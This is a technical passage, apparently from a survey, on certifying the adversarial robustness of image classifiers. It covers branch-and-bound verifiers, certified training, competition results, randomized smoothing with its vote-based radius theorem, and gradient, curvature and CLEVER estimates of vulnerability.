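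The strongest current verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a linear bound, and if it doesn't prove safety, they choose an undecided ReLU, split the problem into its "on" and "off" cases, and bound each case again. In the example above, splitting the first neuron separates x ≥ 0 from x ≤ 0. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron equals x exactly, and replacing the second by (x − 0.5)/2 gives a minimum score of 0.1. For x ≤ 0, both neurons output zero and the score is 0.6. Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof.

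If a case still has a negative bound, the verifier splits it further. A case with no undecided neurons left is linear, so its bound is exact and the procedure must eventually end. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois, computes the bounds on a graphics processor. Splitting a neuron deep in the network constrains a combination of input numbers rather than a single one. The β part of the method adds this constraint to the linear bound with an adjustable multiplier, which avoids solving a separate optimization problem.

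### Why exact answers can take so long

With n undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. For any fixed combination, the network is linear and a standard program quickly finds any counterexample, so the difficulty is in finding a combination that has one.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve many famous hard problems quickly. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c". A ReLU network can represent this puzzle by treating each variable as an input between 0 and 1. The condition above fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. The network's first output sums one such neuron per condition, so when every input is 0 or 1, it is zero only if all conditions hold. A second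 output rules out fractional inputs by summing x − ReLU(2x − 1) over every input x, since this expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Input values that make both outputs zero exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This result concerns the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. Reluplex first analysed 300-neuron networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Some of their properties took days to verify, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers solved all 186 of these problems with a limit of about two minutes each. Four verifiers also solved all 100 problems in a set made by turning 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks.

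Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that despite considerable progress, challenging problems are often infeasible within reasonable computing budgets. A complete verifier that runs out of time fails to settle whether a radius is safe, as an incomplete one can.

### From a yes or no to a radius

A verifier normally checks one budget ε at a time. Bisection turns these results into a radius, because an input that is safe at some ε is also safe at every smaller one. The search starts with a lower end at which the input is known to be safe, such as 0, and an upper end at which it is not, then tests the midpoint. A proof raises the lower end to the midpoint, and a counterexample lowers the upper end to the counterexample's distance. Each test at least halves the remaining range, so ten tests reduce it by a factor of at least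 a thousand.

With a complete verifier that always finishes, both ends of the bisection converge on the adversarial distance. For the score 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), that distance is 1.5. Bisection with linear bounds also converges on 1.5, because the linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs add up to ε for x in [−ε, ε]. The interval upper bounds add up to 2ε, so bisection with intervals converges on 0.75, which is a valid certified radius but only half the adversarial distance.

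Tests at radii close to the adversarial distance tend to be the slowest, because the smallest score is almost zero there and only a nearly exact bound can determine its sign. Researchers can use exact distances to judge how close attacks come to the smallest adversarial perturbation, but most papers report certified accuracy at one or two fixed budgets.

### Training networks that a verifier can handle

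De Palma (2026) observes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that adversarially trained networks withstand many attacks, but verifiers fail to certify them in a reasonable time. Adversarial training does not reduce the number of undecided neurons or narrow their ranges. Certified training addresses this by including the verifier's bounds in the training loss.

The exact worst loss within the budget is as hard to compute as the verification problem. Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on it, as the previous section explained, whereas a sound bound on the margins gives an upper bound:

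**adversarial loss ≤ worst loss ≤ verified loss**

Minimizing the verified loss pushes the network towards weights for which the bound succeeds. Sven Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to do this in 2019. Their training starts with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts emphasis to the verified one, while the perturbation budget grows from zero to its final size over hundreds of passes through the data. Training was unstable without this slow start.

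Interval bounds have worked best for training networks, even though they are the loosest. De Palma attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity, which make the loss easier to minimize.

Training on the verified loss lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs because the loss penalizes errors that no perturbation can cause. In the two-neuron network at ε = 1, the true smallest score is 0.5 but the interval bound is −0.5, so training would alter a classifier that is already safe. Such changes take up capacity that the network could have used to distinguish the classes.

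Newer methods lose less accuracy by mixing the verified and adversarial losses. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average, α times the verified loss plus (1 − α) times the adversarial loss. SABR first finds an adversarial example, then propagates intervals through a small box near it rather than the whole permitted region. Either method's loss may be lower than the worst loss in that region, so a low value doesn't prove robustness. This is acceptable because a branch-and-bound verifier checks the network after training.

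De Palma adds an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The student network learns to keep its internal features on perturbed images close to the teacher's features on the original image, while the certified loss keeps the student verifiable. This significantly improved the balance between ordinary and certified accuracy, and the students became far more certifiable than their teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also trains a student from a teacher, and both have the same seven-layer convolutional architecture.

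The weight α lets a researcher trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of figures can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's full range of best trade-offs, giving every method the same computing budget. Many methods did better than their published results because earlier researchers had not fully tuned them. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates. Recent progress was also far smaller than the original papers suggested, especially at larger budgets.

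### Certified accuracy in ℓ∞

CIFAR-10 papers usually report budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, which allow each colour value of each pixel to change by up to two or eight levels on the 0–255 scale. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained with MTL-IBP that they describe as state of the art, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table adds the timeouts to the certified images to give an upper bound on robust accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages.

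| Dataset and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7-layer | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7-layer, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7-layer | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7-layer, wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
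| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 7-layer | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 7-layer, wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

At 8/255 the verifier can decide almost every image, so robust accuracy is known to within about 1.3 percentage points. That budget also lowers ordinary accuracy from over 83% to about 57%. At 2/255 the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, but it may well be more robust, since its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to almost 75%. The experiment's 2,994 timeouts took about 35 days of computing in total.

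The figures at 8/255 are the best for this kind of training, but some architectures with a built-in Lipschitz bound for ℓ∞ certify more images at that radius. At 2/255, an ℓ2 certificate is a poor substitute for an ℓ∞ one. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 111/255. The best LipNeXt network in the previous section certifies 55.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so its certificates could cover at most that share against ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, compared with 66% for the verifier. This comparison favours the verifier, because LipNeXt was trained for ℓ2.

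### Which networks verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP gives the broadest view of what verifiers can solve, because the organizers run all of them on rented machines of equal cost. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

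Many of these problems concern small control systems. The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on benchmarks that test the robustness of image classifiers.

| Networks | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and small photographs | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
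| Residual, Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Binarized, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose the problems. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they left out images that a simple linear relaxation could verify. Another benchmark takes 60 problems from the six networks in the earlier table and deliberately includes many slow ones. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of these and found 11 counterexamples, leaving 22 unsolved. SuperSimple, an intentionally simple verifier that runs an attack and then linear relaxation without splitting, also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, so the proofs on these networks depend on branch and bound.

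A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems, though some of them let the attacker change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved at a budget of only 1/255. The products inside attention layers make Lipschitz bounds difficult, and they are also hard for verifiers, which must bound the softmax that follows as well. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. SoundnessBench, a separate benchmark, includes hidden counterexamples to detect false proofs.

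The proposers also simplified these transformers so that verifiers could attempt them. The simplified models have two or three layers, with three attention heads per layer, and use a normalization step that is easier to bound. They classify only about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The standard base-size vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as these models.

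## Proving a safe radius for a classifier averaged over random noise

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks that verifiers cannot handle by changing the classifier. The new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, runs the existing one, called the base classifier, on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the class with the most votes. The certificate depends only on the vote, so the base classifier can have any size or architecture.

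In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the guarantee that most later work uses. They applied it to full-resolution ImageNet photographs, for which no other certified defence was feasible at the time.

The noise is Gaussian, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every input value. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, so a perturbation of length 1 hardly changes the set of noisy copies that the base classifier is likely to receive.

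### From votes to a radius

A class's vote share is the probability that the base classifier chooses it on a noisy copy. Let p_A be the share of the winning class A and p_B the share of the runner-up. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every perturbation with ℓ2 length below

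**R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))**

In practice they need only a lower bound p on the winner's share. The runner-up's share is then at most 1 − p, and the formula simplifies to

**R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)**

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. When an attacker moves the input by δ, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by δ. All we know about the base classifier is that it outputs class A on a region containing a share p of the original cloud. The worst case is the region whose share falls the most when the cloud moves. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, shows that this region lies on the side the cloud is moving away from and has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

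In this worst case the boundary is at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the input, and moving by δ brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by the length of δ. The remaining share of A is

**Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)**

In the example, a perturbation of length 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes, and one of length 1.16 could reduce A's share to 50%. Any other base classifier with the same p gives A at least as many votes after a perturbation of the same length.

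The result is also a Lipschitz certificate. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius by treating Φ⁻¹ of each vote share as a score. This score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier, so A's lead over the runner-up shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of perturbation. Dividing the lead by 2/σ gives R.

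Earlier proofs, which used differential privacy or information theory, gave smaller radii for the same votes. *Position* (2025) still rates the worst-case analysis as the best-performing of these approaches.

### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so the certification program estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound p on its share. They set the failure probability α to 0.001, so the bound exceeds the true share in at most 0.1% of runs. If p is not above one half, the program abstains.

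For instance, suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to one class. The confidence bound is then slightly below 0.99, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is just under 1.15.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n votes agree, the lower bound on the class's probability is α^(1/n), because a class with exactly that probability would win every vote with probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere. Ten times as many votes would raise this limit only to about 4.35σ.

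Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. The base classifier has to learn from noisy images, since an ordinary training set contains nothing like them. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' accuracies, in percent, on 500 ImageNet images. The column for radius 0 gives the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy.

| σ | Ceiling on the radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
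|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

With noise of σ = 0.5, certified accuracy drops from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0 because the largest radius the method can certify lies between them. The drop is not evidence of how robust the classifier is at 2.0.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. With 100 votes per image, a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%.

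### What the theorem is tight for

Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight because no larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares but a smoothed answer that changes under that perturbation. For the particular network under test, R may still be far smaller than an input's adversarial distance.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the safe radius equals the adversarial distance. For example, the input (1, 0.5) from the first section lies 0.2 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the classifier assigns a share Φ(0.4), or about 66%, of the input's noisy copies to the same class as the input, and the formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

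At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose certified radius is far smaller than its true adversarial distance. In one version, σ is 1 and the base classifier takes a single feature, answering B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A gets about 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is 0.1. But B's share of the votes is largest at x = 0, because moving in either direction takes more noisy copies out of B's interval. A therefore wins the vote everywhere, and the adversarial distance is infinite.

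More information about the base classifier can close some of this gap. In the example, the vote shares have zero slope at x = 0, but the formula does not use this fact. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use both the gradient of the averaged output and its variance under noise. In regression the output is a number, and the certificate limits how much it can change. Suppose that σ and the variance are both 1 and the output may change by at most 0.5. The variance alone gives a radius of 0.47. If the averaged output also has zero gradient at the input, their formula gives about 0.80. In practice the program must estimate the variance and the gradient from samples, so these certificates are also probabilistic. In their experiment on estimating the rotation of handwritten digits, using gradients gave significantly larger radii than the previous best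 method.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Training can enlarge the certified radii without changing the theorem. Salman and colleagues trained the base classifier on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.

Recent claims of further progress need careful checking. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine smoothing with Lipschitz layers and extra noise inside the network. They report certified accuracies of 55.6% at radius 0.5, 41.1% at 1 and 24.8% at 2. The first and last figures are slightly below the 2019 results of Salman and colleagues. Their comparison also seems to understate the performance of ordinary smoothing. It lists 48.7% at radius 0.25 for σ = 0.25,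 whereas Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5, and the radius is halved in the other entries too. The comparison also omits methods that remove noise from the image before classifying it.

The proof also has a gap. Dhar and colleagues argue that each block of their network magnifies differences by at most 2 and that a stack of blocks does too, but in general two such blocks in a row can magnify a difference by 4. With σ = 0.25, they report that 5.4% of images have a certificate at radius 2, which is 8σ. Certifying that radius from votes alone would take more than 10¹⁶ unanimous votes per image, so the figure must depend on the Lipschitz argument.

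*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on ImageNet and almost ten times faster certification. The method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation and uses it to calculate the effect of the noise. On CIFAR-10 with Laplace noise, its certified accuracy falls from 84.3% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 to 76.1% at a radius of 3, while that of the best earlier method with that noise falls from 60.4% to 7.1%. But the theorem requires a lower bound on the real network's vote share, and a linear approximation can overestimate that share, so the resulting radius is an estimate unless a proof limits the approximation error.

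Even the 2019 results compare well with Lipschitz networks. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of their ImageNet sample, against 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt model. The Lipschitz certificate, however, takes a single run of the network and cannot fail because of unlucky sampling.

### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Cohen and colleagues tested how tight the certificates are by attacking certified ImageNet images at distances beyond the certified radius. They found adversarial examples for some of the images, but they note that the attack did not use quite the right objective, because raising the base classifier's average loss over the noisy copies does not necessarily change the majority vote.

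Suppose a classifier with two classes votes on three noisy copies of an input. Under one perturbation, it gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001. The average loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) is about 3.1, almost all of it from the third copy, but the correct class still wins by two votes to one. Under another perturbation, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on every copy. The average loss is only about 0.9, but the correct class loses all three votes.

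Salman and colleagues used an attack that averages the probabilities over noisy copies first and then takes the loss, which favours the second perturbation. They tested it on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. With one noisy copy per step, it did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. It grew stronger with more copies, up to about 128, and narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, which shows that part of the gap had come from weak attacks.

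A classifier's robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The certified accuracy of the new CIFAR-10 classifiers was higher than the earlier classifiers' accuracy under attack, so the new ones must be more robust, and the improvement isn't due only to tighter certificates.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reports accuracy under attack up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy and attributes the gap to a cautious confidence bound based on only 200 votes. But the attacks were designed for a different model, a set of decision trees, and transferred to the smoothed classifier, so they may have been weak, which would also leave a large gap. The mismatched norms also complicate the comparison.

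### When a violation refutes the certificate

A smoothed certificate is about which class wins the vote. An adversarial example for the base classifier does not refute it, because one wrong answer is only one vote. An abstention does not refute it either. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the vote almost even just inside the certified radius, so the prediction program often abstains even though the true winner has not changed.

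To show a violation, an attacker must find a perturbation within the certified radius and collect enough fresh votes to establish statistically that another class wins there. If the attacker checks 10,000 perturbed inputs, each with a failure probability of 0.001, about ten checks could give the wrong winner by chance. Confirming a violation therefore requires a much smaller failure probability.

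Even a confirmed violation may only mean that the original sample was unlucky. If each of 10,000 certificates had the maximum permitted 0.001 chance of being false, ten would be false on average, and twelve or more would be false about 30% of the time. Twelve violations would therefore be no evidence against the method. Twenty or more would occur only about 0.3% of the time and would be strong evidence that something is wrong. This calculation must include all the certificates searched, and each must use independent noise.

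Another test is to rerun the certification many times on one suspicious input, with fresh noise each time. If a confirmed counterexample exists at some distance, at most about one run in a thousand should certify a radius beyond it. Repeated false certificates would point to an error in the program or the proof. Rounding errors are one possible cause, since the theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

False certificates have little effect on the overall accuracy figures. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects certified accuracy for them. Applied to a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images, with 99.9% confidence, it gives a lower bound of about 48%. The choice of images adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

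### Large images and the ℓ∞ norm

Gaussian smoothing works much less well against ℓ∞ perturbations of large images. By the conversion from the first section, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d for an input of d numbers. No other conversion can improve on this, because for every perturbation with ℓ2 length above R, including one that changes every number by slightly more than R/√d, some base classifier with the same vote shares gives a different smoothed answer.

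The loss is tolerable for small images and small budgets. On CIFAR-10, covering an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 0.435. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at that radius, slightly more than the 66% that α,β-CROWN proved for the best network in the previous section. The smoothed certificates, however, hold only with high probability. A budget of 8/255 requires a radius of about 1.74, and at 1.75 their best certified accuracy was 25%, compared with about 35% for the verifier.

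An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so the ℓ2 radius is divided by √d ≈ 388 to get the guarantee per pixel. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 protects against changes of only a third of a brightness level per pixel. Protecting against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. To prove that radius with 100,000 votes, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

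Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images can tolerate more noise. Doubling an image's height and width lets the classifier average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. The designer can therefore double σ, which doubles the certified ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

Other noise distributions help in other norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) used uniform noise to certify 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 40% for earlier work with Laplace noise. This doesn't help against ℓ∞ attacks. Changing each of the d input numbers by ε has an ℓ1 size of εd, so an ℓ1 radius has to be divided by d to get an ℓ∞ radius, while an ℓ2 radius is divided by only √d.

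## Estimating vulnerability from local gradients and curvature

The certificates in the last three sections each require a specially designed or trained network, a network small enough to analyse, or a vote over noisy copies of the input in place of the network's own answer. Researchers who accept an estimate instead of a proof start from the gradient of the network's scores, which can be computed for any differentiable network. This requires no special training, and the estimate describes the original network rather than a modified version.

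The gradient estimate also doesn't depend on a particular attack, so it provides an independent check. Weng and colleagues object that measuring robustness by the perturbations an attack finds mixes the fragility of the network with the strength of the attack. They suggest that if the gradient estimate puts the decision boundary much closer to the input than any attack has reached, a more effective attack may exist.

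### The slope of the loss

The simplest estimate uses a single gradient of the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. The loss is almost linear over a short enough distance, so an attack of size ε raises it by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) tested how much of real networks' vulnerability this approximation explains.

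The linear classifier from the first section, with score 3x₁ − 4x₂, gives the input (1, 0.5) a margin of 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73 and a loss of 0.313. The gradient of the loss has an ℓ1 norm of about 1.88, so an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.01 should raise the loss by 0.0188. The actual rise is 0.0193.

The first-order prediction is less accurate for larger perturbations. The classifier's answer changes when the probability falls to one half, where the loss is 0.693. The first-order formula predicts that this happens at ε = 0.20, but the true distance is 0.143. The scores in this example are exactly linear, so the error comes entirely from the curvature of the loss. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of the margin's gradient is therefore a better way to estimate the distance, and it gives the exact value here.

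### Vulnerability and image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the first-order formula to predict how vulnerability depends on d, the number of input values. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of d pixels. Networks usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the neuron's output at the same scale however many inputs it has. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, so the output changes by about d × ε/√d = ε√d. With random noise of the same size, most of the pixels' effects cancel and the output changes by only about ε.

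Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted that vulnerability grows in proportion to the input dimension d, but their argument didn't account for weights shrinking as d grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows in proportion to √d for networks of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU activations. The number and arrangement of the layers make almost no difference. By this rule, a network that takes 224 by 224 pixel photographs is about seven times as sensitive to changes of a given size per pixel as one that takes CIFAR-10 images.

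The proof covers only networks with freshly initialized weights and no residual connections. To test whether the rule holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. The copies add no information, so any extra vulnerability must come from the networks rather than from harder images. The researchers trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps up the gradient of the loss while staying within the budget.

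The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training weakened this effect and, when strong enough, almost eliminated it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way for real 256-pixel photographs from a 12-class version of ImageNet, shrunk to different sizes.

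A separate experiment compared CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways, some with gradient penalties and some on adversarial examples. Networks with the same average gradient norm were almost equally vulnerable, however they were trained. Penalizing the gradient also gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on PGD examples, even though PGD takes several steps and could exploit curvature. These results are good evidence that the first-order term accounts for most of the vulnerability at these budgets.

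However, the perturbation budgets were very small. The comparison of training methods limited changes to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 brightness levels, and the tests of image size limited them to 0.2 of a level. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about six times the larger of these. A linear approximation is most accurate for tiny perturbations, so its success at these budgets does not show that it works at 8/255.

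Gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and the difference grew during training, so an estimate made on the training set would understate the vulnerability to attacks on new inputs. Late in training, test accuracy improved slightly while the networks became much more vulnerable, so stopping early worked as a partial defence.

### Adding curvature

For the margin 1 − t − 2t² from the first section, the first-order distance is 1 but the true distance is 0.5, because the slope gets steeper as t increases. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes, and a limit on curvature turns the first-order estimate into a lower bound on the true distance.

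In this section, m is the margin at the input, g the ℓ2 norm of the margin's gradient there, and M a limit on the size of the curvature in every direction. Moving away from the input, the margin at first falls at a rate of at most g, and this rate can grow by at most M per unit of distance. After a distance t the margin is therefore at least

**m − gt − Mt²/2**

No perturbation can change the answer while this expression is positive. Solving for the t at which it reaches zero gives the safe distance

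**(−g + √(g² + 2Mm)) / M**

In the example, m = 1 and g = 1, and M = 4 because the slope 1 + 4t grows by 4 per unit. The square root is √(1 + 8) = 3, so the distance is (−1 + 3)/4 = 0.5, which equals the true value. As M approaches zero, the formula approaches the first-order distance m/g.

The best local Lipschitz bound for the same margin was 0.39. That bound uses the steepest slope in the region for the whole path, whereas the curvature bound starts with the slope at the input and allows it to increase along the path. With several rival classes, the bound is the smallest of the distances computed for each, as before.

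The formula gives a certificate only if M is a proven bound on the curvature throughout the region, not just a measurement at the input. For example, the score 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) has zero gradient and zero curvature at x = 0, so an estimate from that point alone would put the boundary infinitely far away, when it is actually at x = 1.

### Proving a limit on curvature

In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) derived what they believe to be the first proven bounds on the curvature of deep networks. Their method needs smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because the slope of ReLU jumps at zero, where no finite M can bound the curvature.

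In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron contributes a term to the curvature equal to its output weight times its squared input weight times the second derivative of its activation function. Only the second derivative depends on the input, and for the sigmoid it lies between −0.096 and 0.096. A neuron with input weight 4 and output weight 3 therefore adds at most 3 × 16 × 0.096, or about 4.6. With many inputs, the squared weights become a matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues bound the curvature.

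For deeper networks, the limit on curvature contains the square of the product of the layers' spectral norms, the same product that appears in the simplest Lipschitz bound. The limit therefore loosens very quickly with depth. Singla and Feizi counter this by adding the limit to the training loss, which pushes the network towards weights that keep it small.

With a proved M, the formula above gives a certified radius. Singla and Feizi use M in another way, which can find the exact distance to the decision boundary. They look for the nearest point where two classes tie by minimizing half the squared distance from the input plus η times the score difference. The squared-distance term curves upwards by 1 in every direction, so if the score difference never curves downwards by more than M, the sum is bowl-shaped for any η up to 1/M, and gradient descent finds its lowest point. The best choice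 of η gives a certified radius, and if the lowest point lies on the decision boundary, no boundary point is closer to the input.

The table compares the average radii from this method with those from linear bounds, for sigmoid networks that classify handwritten digits. Each average covers 150 correctly classified images.

| Layers | Curvature penalty in training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Mean ℓ2 radius from curvature | Mean ℓ2 radius from linear bounds |
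|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 98.37 | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 2 | yes | 98.08 | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 3 | no | 98.37 | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 3 | yes | 97.71 | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | no | 98.39 | 0.005 | 0.195 |
| 4 | yes | 97.41 | 1.053 | 0.406 |

Without the penalty, the mean radius from the curvature bound is about a hundred times smaller with four layers than with two, and the linear bounds give much larger radii on the deeper networks. With the penalty, the curvature bound gives radii more than twice as large as the linear bounds do, and accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. Using a somewhat stronger penalty, Singla and Feizi found the provably closest boundary point for 44% of test images with two layers, 23% with three and 20% with four. Without a penalty, they found it for about 2% of images with two layers and almost none with more.

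Singla and Feizi normally compute these radii against only the runner-up class. Another class can be closer, so a certificate against every class could be smaller. The radii are also for small, fully connected networks. They leave CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison with other provable defences because shallow networks of this kind classify it poorly.

The curvature certificate thus lacks much of the original appeal of gradient estimates, because it requires smooth activations and, for networks with more than two layers, special training. For large ReLU networks, researchers have to estimate the steepness instead of proving a bound on it.

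### Sampling the steepest gradient

The best-known estimate is CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which Weng and colleagues published in 2018. It starts from the local Lipschitz certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko, which divides the margin by the largest gradient norm in a ball around the input. Weng and colleagues extended this certificate to ReLU networks and replaced the largest norm, which nobody can compute for a large network, with a statistical estimate.

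For one image and one rival class, the program does the following:

1. It picks 1,024 random points in a ball of radius 5 around the image, computes the gradient of the score difference at each, and keeps the largest dual norm.
2. It repeats this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima from about half a million gradients.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which becomes the estimate of the largest gradient norm in the ball.
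4. It divides the margin by that estimate. The score is the result, or 5 if the result is larger.

For an attack that may aim at any class, the program repeats the procedure for every rival and keeps the smallest score.

The third step uses extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent random values converges to a distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper limit, because the gradient norm cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant.

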